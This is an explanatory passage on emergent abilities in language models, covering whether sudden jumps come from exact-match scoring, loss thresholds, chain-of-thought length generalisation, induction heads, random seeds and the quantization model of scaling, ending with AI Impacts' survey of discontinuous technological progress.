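| MMLU (57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The last row shows that a flat curve can still rise at larger model sizes. GPT-3 failed this test at every size, and its makers suspected that the model's design was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed the test without that change, just by being larger.

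The size at which an ability appears varies between models. With 62 billion parameters, PaLM did better than guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, had not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 100 per cent on simple addition and subtraction.

### A smooth improvement and an unforgiving score

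Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. As models grow, their loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly.
2. The probability p of the right token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as right only if every token in it is right.
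4. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L.
5. For long answers, p^L stays near zero while p improves a great deal, and then climbs steeply.
6. Small tests cannot detect the low accuracy of small models, and researchers have only a few large models to test, so the climb looks even more sudden.

The formula in the fourth step comes from multiplying probabilities. The first token is right with probability p. In a fraction p of those cases the second is right as well, which makes p × p, and each further token brings another factor of p. For an answer of five tokens:

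| p | Whole answer right (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.1% | 2.50 |
| 0.60 | 7.8% | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | 16.8% | 1.50 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

The values in the last column fall linearly as p rises. They approximate the *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

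With answers of only five tokens, accuracy climbs fairly steadily as models grow. Suppose that the loss per token starts at 1.39 and halves with each tenfold increase in size. Then p, the probability of getting each token right, rises through 0.25, 0.50, 0.71, 0.84 and 0.92, and accuracy rises through 0.1, 3, 18, 42 and 65 per cent. But if researchers have only the first, second and fifth of these models, they see 0.1, 3 and 65 per cent, which looks more like a jump. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model will also score exactly zero about nine times in ten. With longer answers, the appearance of a jump depends less on missing data, because accuracy rises more sharply with p. With 20 tokens, it is 1.2 per cent at p = 0.8 and 82 per cent at p = 0.99.

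### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four GPT-3 models publicly available in early 2023, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the token edit distance of the same answers improved smoothly. With more test questions, the researchers found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

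This is good evidence that the small models had some ability. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth, because there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the range that contains most of the jump. The published scores on longer sums also suggest that the formula is incomplete. If GPT-3 gets 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, it gets each digit right with a probability of about 0.93. At that rate it should get roughly three quarters of four-digit additions right, but it got only a quarter. The calculation is crude, since a token can hold several digits and some sums have an extra digit, but the gap is large. GPT-3 was apparently less accurate on each digit when the numbers were longer, which the choice of score cannot explain.

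The next test used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. For each task, metric and model family, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the total rise in the score with the typical change from one model size to the next. A large ratio suggests a jump. At most five of the 39 metrics ever showed one. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice accuracy gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and otherwise none. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics, but a more direct comparison also suggested that jumps depend on the metric. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared under the *Brier score*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are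 from the truth.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single characters, but abruptly when scored on whether they classified a whole series correctly.

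The image experiments show that the way a task is scored can create a jump, but not how often this has happened with language models. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some of the reported abilities seem to be mirages and that language models may have others that are not. They admit that errors on different tokens are not independent.

### What a smooth score leaves unexplained

Smooth improvement had been reported before 2023. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that the loss on right answers fell smoothly as models grew, both for arithmetic and for questions about the first and second presidents of the United States. Yet the answers to the questions about presidents changed in kind. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only the largest distinguished between them. Wei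 and colleagues had also measured the loss on six BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved at sizes where accuracy was still at the level of guessing, but they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise.

Wei's main reply, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, is that a smooth score would be very valuable if it let researchers forecast the sharp one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may be choosing smooth scores in hindsight, since they tend to look for one after the usual score has jumped. The formula p^L could in principle provide a forecast. Someone who measured p as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in three models and expected 0.8 in the next could predict an accuracy of 33 per cent on five-token answers. But they would have to pick the task and the score in advance,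 and the errors would have to be close to independent.

Wei also defends exact match as the score that people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is hardly more useful than −2.591, even though it is closer. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want from the model. Wei's argument is compatible with their claim that the model's underlying behaviour changes gradually, but it means that a gradual change can take users by surprise.

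Some gains remain sudden even when measured with smooth scores. Wei points to a large kink in the loss when models convert text from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling. On some other tasks, scores that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact-match scores.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add, starting from different random parameters, and tested them on longer numbers. It scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities and so avoids an artificial threshold. The runs still fell into two separate groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not, much like the Pythia runs that did or did not learn to continue a repeating sequence. If researchers train only one model of each size, as they usually must when models are expensive,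 a jump between two sizes may partly reflect which group each run happened to fall into.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* fairly concludes that the choice of score explains some, but not all, of the reported sudden gains. The review cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in losses on single examples and in models' internal workings.

### Thresholds in the loss

Model size is a poor guide to when an ability appears, because a small model with more or better training data can outperform a larger one. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted ability against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of the same data.

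Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems (GSM8K) in English and in Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

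Du and colleagues then checked MMLU and C-Eval with smooth scores. The probability of the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explain that this doesn't count as progress, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On each question with four options, a model that knows nothing might give a random option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its average Brier score would be 1.02, where lower is better. If it learned only to give every option 0.25, its score would improve to 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' scores were no better than 0.75. The same effect could account for part of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score.

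On this view, an ability can emerge with size because larger models reach a lower loss. Under the invented scaling law used earlier, the loss reaches 2.2 at about 470 million parameters. If a task had its threshold at that loss, smaller models trained on the same amount of data would be unable to do it, and scores would start to climb just above that size.

Once researchers have found the threshold for an ability, they could test that ability on a small model trained for a long time and expect the same result from a larger model with the same loss. But if all the scores are at chance, they can't tell where the threshold is, or whether there is one. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this particular mixture of text and way of splitting it into tokens. Pretraining loss is also a poor predictor of what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, as Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show.

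### Forecasts from small models

Forecasting a benchmark score from small models requires predicting both how the loss falls with model size and how the score depends on the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* that predicting even the loss can take many training runs. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. At each size, they tried different combinations of *hyperparameters*, settings that researchers choose before training, such as how far to change the parameters at each step. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations per size. They could see one with 64, and it was accurate with 256.

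Small models need careful tuning because fewer settings work well for them. Only 7.9 per cent of the combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A team that tries just a few settings may therefore mistake badly tuned small models for a failure of the scaling law. Lourie and colleagues found that small errors add up during extrapolation even when the models are well tuned.

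The second part is less reliable. Lourie and colleagues cite their own 2025 finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve with scale in a regular way. They place more trust in another 2025 finding, by Mayilvahanan and others, that models pretrained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, design or tokens. This agrees with Du's result. Researchers can therefore compare two designs by the loss of small models and expect the one with the lower loss to be more capable, but they can't predict from this what it will be able to do.

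Long answers also magnify any error in the forecast. Suppose a team expects each token to be right with probability 0.95, but the true figure is 0.93. For a five-token answer, the team predicts 77 per cent accuracy and gets 70. For 50 tokens, it predicts 7.7 per cent and gets 2.7, so its prediction is nearly three times the actual accuracy.

### When the jump is real

Exact match can make a gradual improvement look sudden. When the task is a long series of steps, though, the same arithmetic describes a real change in what a model can do. Suppose a job consists of T steps, each succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of finishing is p^T. Setting this to one half and solving for T gives the length of job that the model completes half the time:

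T = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of finishing 5 steps | Chance of finishing 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 steps | 59% | almost 0% |
| 0.99 | about 69 steps | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps | 99.5% | 74% |

Each time the per-step error rate falls to a tenth, the model can do jobs about ten times as long. When per-step accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.999, scores on a benchmark of five-step problems barely change, but on 300-step jobs the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Partial credit would make this curve smoother, but it would not make the failed jobs more useful.

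The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors are independent. Its estimate is too low if errors are concentrated in certain jobs. For example, suppose a model never fails on half of its jobs and succeeds at 98 per cent of steps on the rest. Its average success rate per step is still 0.99, but it finishes about half of all 500-step jobs, whereas the formula gives less than 1 per cent. The estimate is also too low if the model can notice and correct its mistakes, and too high if one mistake leads to others or if steps get harder as the job gets longer.

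### Writing out the steps

Language models can turn a hard question into a series of easier steps by writing down intermediate results, a method called *chain of thought*. Wei and colleagues class this as an emergent ability in their survey, because it beat asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. They suggest that small models cannot sustain a long, coherent line of reasoning. The formula for p^T is consistent with this. If a solution needs ten steps, a model that gets 80 per cent of steps right will finish only 11 per cent of solutions, which may be worse than its accuracy when answering directly, while a model that gets 98 per cent right will finish 82 per cent.

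Training can greatly reduce the model size needed for a gain. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the working for eight-digit additions, writing it out helped models with as few as 40 million parameters.

The way a trained model is tested can also produce a jump in its score. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gave models calculations and checked the first 15 significant digits of their answers. When GPT-5's reasoning setting was raised from minimum to maximum, its accuracy rose from 14.2 to 97.8 per cent on multiplication and from 6.6 to 91.4 per cent on division. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less on multiplication, rising from 20.6 to 42.2 per cent. A single arithmetic score therefore means little without the test conditions.

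### Problems longer than any in training

A model that has learned a step well might repeat it more times than any training example required. This is *length generalisation*, a form of OOD generalisation in which the parts are familiar but the combination is new. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) offers a theory of when it should work. At each step, the model reads the current state of the problem and writes the next k tokens, which become part of the new state. The same model handles every step, so it never has to learn the whole problem at once.

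Their main result bounds the loss on the final answer:

final loss ≤ (B·k / ln 2) × (sum of the losses on the T separate steps)

where B is the highest loss that a single token can have. The reasoning behind it is short. If the model picks a wrong token, the right one had a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that token was at least ln 2. Averaged over the k tokens of the step, that is at least (ln 2)/k. A step with a low average loss can therefore go wrong only rarely. If the average loss is 0.0001 and k is 10, an error occurs in at most 0.14 per cent of cases. The chance that at least one of T steps goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so over 100 such steps it is at most about 14 per cent. Unlike p^T, this sum does not require the errors to be independent.

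The bound can still grow in proportion to the number of steps, T. Because examples of every step train the same model, the part of the bound due to limited training data grows more slowly, in proportion to √(T/n), where n is the number of training examples for each step.

The guarantee holds only if each written state contains everything the next step needs. The steps must also resemble those in training, or the bound gains an extra term for the difference. The theory covers only training on correct examples of steps, not reinforcement learning.

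To test it, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to apply operations such as reversing or duplicating to strings of symbols. The columns show what each model trained on, and the rows how many operations it then had to carry out:

| Operations in the test | One-step examples | Three-step examples | Three- and five-step examples | Three-step examples, answer only |
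|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 63.1% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 36.3% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 22.3% | 79.3% | 90.4% | 5.1% |

Models that wrote out their steps did far better on longer problems than the model that gave only the answer. Adding a few longer examples to the training data also helped a lot. In another experiment, the researchers included one operation only in single-step training examples. Depending on the operation, the models still solved 67 to 87 per cent of nine-step problems. When the written steps no longer repeated the current string and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4 to 67.6 per cent, as the condition about complete states would suggest.

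The results also show how badly the assumption of independent, equally likely errors can fail. The model trained on single steps solved 91.8 per cent of three-step problems, so the formula predicts that it would solve 0.918³, or 77 per cent, of nine-step problems. It solved 22 per cent. One likely reason is that lists of nine operations, or strings lengthened by several duplications, are unfamiliar to a model trained only on single steps. The steps in a long problem would then differ from those in training, and the condition for the guarantee would not hold.

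Reinforcement learning, which this theory leaves out, has its own difficulty with long problems, because the model usually gets a reward only if its final answer is right. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simple puzzle. The model receives a starting point and the arrows of two separate chains in scrambled order, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the puzzle in a single step for chains of every length, but it can solve it by following one arrow at a time.

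They proved that rewarding only the final answer can teach a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the arrows, if enough training puzzles start near the end of a chain. The model then solves puzzles that start further away than any in training. Without short puzzles, training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain. An untrained model that starts far from the end will almost certainly jump to the wrong place along the way, and after that it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. A score without partial credit can therefore slow learning as well as hide progress.

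Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They graded each problem by how much reasoning it takes and tested the model on problems of grade 15:

| Training problems | Accuracy at grade 15 |
|---|---|
| Grade 15 only | 52.9% |
| Grades 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Grades 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

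The model trained only on problems up to grade 10 did far better on grade 15 problems than the one trained only on grade 15. A second model, which had first learned from worked solutions to easier problems, gave similar results at grade 20. It scored 43.2 per cent after training on grade 20 alone and 78.7 per cent after training on grades 1 to 17. Easy problems alone are not enough, however. Training on only very simple ones also failed, and the proof assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for following the arrows in the right direction.

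Going from grade 10 to grade 15 is also a modest extrapolation. If the grade were the number of steps and errors were independent, a model that solved 91.6 per cent of 15-step problems would solve 42 per cent of 150-step problems. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that the true figure would be lower, because after only nine steps their models were less accurate than independent errors would predict.

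## How language models learn to repeat a pattern: sudden change under a smooth loss

Benchmark scores usually come from finished models, often only one of each size, so it is hard to tell what changed inside a model when its score jumped. Repeating a pattern is much simpler than arithmetic or answering exam questions. Researchers have timed when this ability appears during training, traced it to particular attention heads, and made it appear earlier by changing what those heads attend to.

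### One prompt, fifty training runs

In the fifty Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the ability to copy a string of numbers appeared suddenly, and when it appeared depended on the random seed. The probability of the correct number jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Larger models learned to copy earlier on average and more reliably.

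These results answer the objection that jumps come from the choice of metric, because the metric here is the probability of a single-token answer, which would have shown partial progress. A steady rise in the model's internal score for a token (its logit) can still produce an S-shaped curve in the token's probability, but the model's attention also changed sharply at the same moment.

The sudden change is clearest for a single prompt. Different prompts for the same copying task became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. Baherwani and colleagues therefore studied prompts one by one. They found similar jumps on single prompts for three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

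### How two heads copy a pattern

*Induction heads* are attention heads that can continue a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model reads as the two tokens "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" appears again later.

1. A head in an early layer passes information from each token to the one after it. The first "ley" now carries the information that "Durs" came before it.
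2. At the second "Durs", a head in a later layer puts most of its weight on tokens that carry this information, and so on "ley".
3. That head then raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

The second head is the induction head. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random sequences that never occurred in training, so it is a simple case of OOD generalisation. It relies on the assumption that what followed a token earlier in the text will follow it again. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" the first two times and by "Potter" the third. Once induction heads had formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter".

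Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. To measure how much a model gained from earlier text, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change was large enough to make a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas the effect of learning arithmetic would be far too small to see.

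One-layer models cannot pass the first head's result to a second head, and they showed neither induction heads nor much of the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the benefit of earlier text. This is strong evidence for small models, but the evidence for large ones is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as the improvement, and some other change at that moment could be responsible for both.

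The heads that do the copying can also change while the ability remains stable. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters and found that the ability appeared early in all of them, but that different heads took over the copying as training continued.

### Giving an earlier model a later model's attention

Baherwani and colleagues used a form of *patching* to test whether attention was what held the models back. They took the first saved copy that could solve a prompt and the copy saved just before it. They ran the prompt through the later copy and recorded how one head distributed its weight over the tokens. Then they ran the prompt through the earlier copy, forcing the same head to use the recorded weights without changing any of that copy's parameters.

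They tried patching each head in turn, then patched together the 16 that had raised the probability of the right token most. No single head was enough, but the 16 together recovered most of the difference between the two copies of the model. The earlier model could therefore already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right tokens. In the copying task, heads that had spread their attention almost evenly later attended to the previous token or to the token that should come next.

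The experiment makes the ability appear only one saved copy earlier, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. But in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for two different copying prompts shared about six heads on average, several times more than expected by chance, so the heads were not specific to one prompt.

### Why a nearly right pattern can be useless

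Baherwani and colleagues studied why attention patterns are hard to learn, using a task where the right pattern is known. The *parity* of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Their model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each the parity of three particular input bits, without being told which three.

Suppose one output depends on bits 2, 7 and 11, and the model uses only bits 2 and 7. Bit 11 is 1 half the time and reverses the answer when it is, so the model is right half the time, no better than guessing. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that this holds for every wrong set of bits, however close it is to the right one. Accuracy therefore gives no sign that two of a model's three bits are correct.

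The loss in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment fell in steps. In one step that they examined, two attention heads together learned which three input bits determined one of the outputs. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the bottleneck had been finding the bits rather than combining them.

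Patterns of medium sparsity were the hardest. With 16 input bits, a model whose outputs each depended on eight of them made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the bonus it learned the task in under 1,000. One likely reason is the number of possible patterns:

| Bits that matter | Possible sets among 16 bits | Possible sets among 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 560 | 4,960 |
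| Half | 12,870 | about 601 million |
| All | 1 | 1 |

With 32 bits, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless one bit mattered or all of them did.

However, training gradually picks out the bits that matter rather than searching blindly through these sets. A blind search would sometimes succeed by luck almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million short runs. They showed that the first adjustments to the parameters already differ slightly between the bits that matter and the others, and that training amplifies this difference long before the error falls. They also found that runs with the same starting parameters took similar times even when they received different examples. Different starting parameters may therefore explain why the Pythia runs learned to copy at such different times, though language is a much messier task than parity.

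Attention is hard to learn for a further reason, which Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) worked out for a simplified transformer in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Only one of the T tokens in the model's input matters, and the model has to learn both to attend to that token and to turn it into an answer. Attention is even at first, so the relevant token makes up only 1/T of the mixture and the model learns very slowly how to use it. Attending more to the token doesn't help until the model has learned something about how to use it. Each kind of progress then speeds up the other, and the loss drops suddenly.

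In this model, the wait before the drop grows roughly in proportion to T·√d, where T is the length of the input and d is the number of values that describe each token. Doubling the input length doubles the wait, and including the relevant token twice halves it. The wait grew faster in full transformers that had to recall which of several symbols had followed a given one. Doubling the number of pairs in their input made the wait about 4.8 times as long. Repetition in the training data shortened the wait by up to a factor of four, but too much repetition led the models to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent symbol.

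### When the jump comes

A model can change suddenly without a sudden change in its training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training examples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Influential examples from other periods worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the period of the jump. The contributions seem to accumulate steadily until the heads form.

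The time of the jump also follows a rule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of texts per training step, B, and the length of each text in tokens, C. Induction heads began to form after about

574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 46 million tokens. With 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, it is about 820 million. The formula's values had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Unlike the measures that revealed the gradual progress behind grokking, it uses only quantities that a developer knows before training starts. It has limits, though. With texts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed at all.

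Model size made no significant difference to this timing, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to copy earlier. These results may be compatible, because the two studies timed different events. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the strongest head began to attend to the right token, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model's top answer to one prompt became correct. Induction heads might begin to form at the same time in models of every size, and larger models might then become reliable sooner, though neither study tested this.

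### One run per size

If success depends partly on the random start, a comparison of one small model with one large model can be misleading. Suppose that a run either learns a task and scores 90 per cent or fails and scores 0, and that the chance of learning it rises steadily over five model sizes:

| Size | Chance of learning the task | Average score over many runs | Score in one possible set of single runs |
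|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The last column appears to show a threshold between the third and fourth sizes. With one run per size, the results will show a clean threshold at some point in the size range about 57 per cent of the time. In most of the other cases, some model will do worse than a smaller one. The average over many runs rises by the same amount with each step up in size.

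*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found this pattern in real training runs. For the addition task, the researchers trained 200 models of each size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Depending on the random seed they picked, their graph could show a sharp jump or a nearly straight line.

There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller size. No two-layer model could add numbers longer than those in training, while some three-layer models could. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded. A researcher who did only one run at each size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed.

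Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the final parameters with random ones, and trained each model further on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10 per cent exam questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around that level or above it. The two groups were also visible in the loss. But the lower group had mostly failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so we can infer little from this jump about knowledge of the exam subjects.

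Random starts can also determine which of two rules a model learns. The same paper trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. It then tested them on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0, despite having the same design and the same kind of training data. As with the red pixel, the training examples fitted more than one rule, and here even the learner's inductive bias depended on chance.

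### Why larger models succeed more often

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one. On the parity task, adding heads helped even when each head was made smaller to keep the overall width the same.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Each training example of a rare task adjusts the model's parameters slightly towards solving that task. In a small model, the common tasks need the same parameters, so later examples of them undo the adjustment before the rare task comes up again. A large model has room to learn the common tasks well, after which they cause only weak adjustments and progress on the rare task accumulates.

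To check this, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks briefly learned the task each time it appeared and then lost it, while wide ones kept most of what they had learned. The researchers also inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In the simplified networks, small models could have represented a solution to any single task. A small model's failure may therefore depend on what else is in its training data, and training it on more examples of the task might be enough to remove the apparent threshold.

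### Many small jumps add up to a smooth curve

If abilities appear suddenly, the smoothness of the overall loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a language model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact or a simple skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Their argument has three assumptions:

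1. Each prediction depends on one quantum, and the loss on it is higher by a fixed amount until the model learns that quantum.
2. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first.
3. The frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays the extra loss on every prediction that needs a later one. Its distance above the lowest possible loss is therefore proportional to

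Σ k^−(α+1), summed over all k > n

For large n, the sum is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N. The distance above the floor then falls as N^−α, as in an ordinary scaling law.

With α = 1, the shares are 0.608/k², so the first quantum matters for 60.8 per cent of predictions, the second for 15.2 per cent and the third for 6.8 per cent. If a missing quantum adds 1 to the loss, the average loss falls as follows:

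| Quanta learned | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.019 |

Each doubling roughly halves the distance. Learning the hundredth quantum lowers the loss by a full point on the predictions that need it, but lowers the average loss by only 0.00006, which is too small to see in the overall curve.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and confirmed that this can happen. The networks learned individual tasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, used 64 such tasks and found that the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task.

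These experiments show only that the explanation is possible, because the researchers built the quanta into the data. The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved gradually depend on several quanta. That could be true, but the theory can then fit both sharp and smooth curves, which makes it hard to refute. The researchers accept that a gradual underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

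They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the parameters of a small Pythia model. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. Pythia's scaling law implied that the frequencies of the quanta should fall with an exponent of about −1.08, and the group sizes gave −1.24. With an uncertainty of at least 0.2, this result is compatible with the theory but is not a severe test of it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training and that many of the groups don't correspond to skills a person would recognise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with the number of training steps.

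### From copying to complex abilities

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Minniti and colleagues found that networks tended to learn more frequent parity tasks first when the tasks were equally difficult, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. But frequency isn't enough when one skill builds on another. For example, computing x⁸ may be much easier to learn if the network first learns squaring and then applies it three times. In their experiments, networks usually learned the basic task before the one built on it, but most learned the second task directly when it was five times as common.

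If a complex ability depends on several skills that a model learns at widely separated times, performance may improve in stages. In one of Minniti and colleagues' tasks, which combined two parities, the loss fell partway when the network learned the first parity and the rest of the way when it learned the second. If the model learns the skills close together, or cannot perform the task at all until it has learned the last one, the ability will seem to appear all at once.

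Nobody has yet traced a complex ability in this way. Baherwani and colleagues' language models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and their tasks were elementary. Zucchet and colleagues note that most reported jumps in large models appear on graphs of performance against total computation, which combines model size with length of training. On those graphs, a model that was too small to learn a task looks the same as one that hadn't trained long enough to reach the drop.

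## Thirty-seven technologies and how often progress jumped

A model can abruptly learn to copy a pattern without any jump in what the world's best technology can do. From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated whether technology itself has tended to advance in jumps. The group looked at 37 trends (38 in its tables), such as ship size and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the group found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and five that each brought between ten and a hundred years.

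### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions through questions on Facebook and Quora, private conversations and a bounty, and also searched Google Images for steep graphs. The researchers did not finish examining about fifty of the suggestions. They chose technologies and metrics for which they could find data. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, one metric was the weight of cotton a person could clean in a day.

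For each new record on a roughly straight trend, they calculated

size of the jump = (new record − old record) / past progress per year − years since the old record

If the trend is exponential, the calculation uses the logarithms of the records instead of the records themselves. Because of the subtraction at the end, a century's worth of progress in one step doesn't count as a jump if it follows a century of stagnation.

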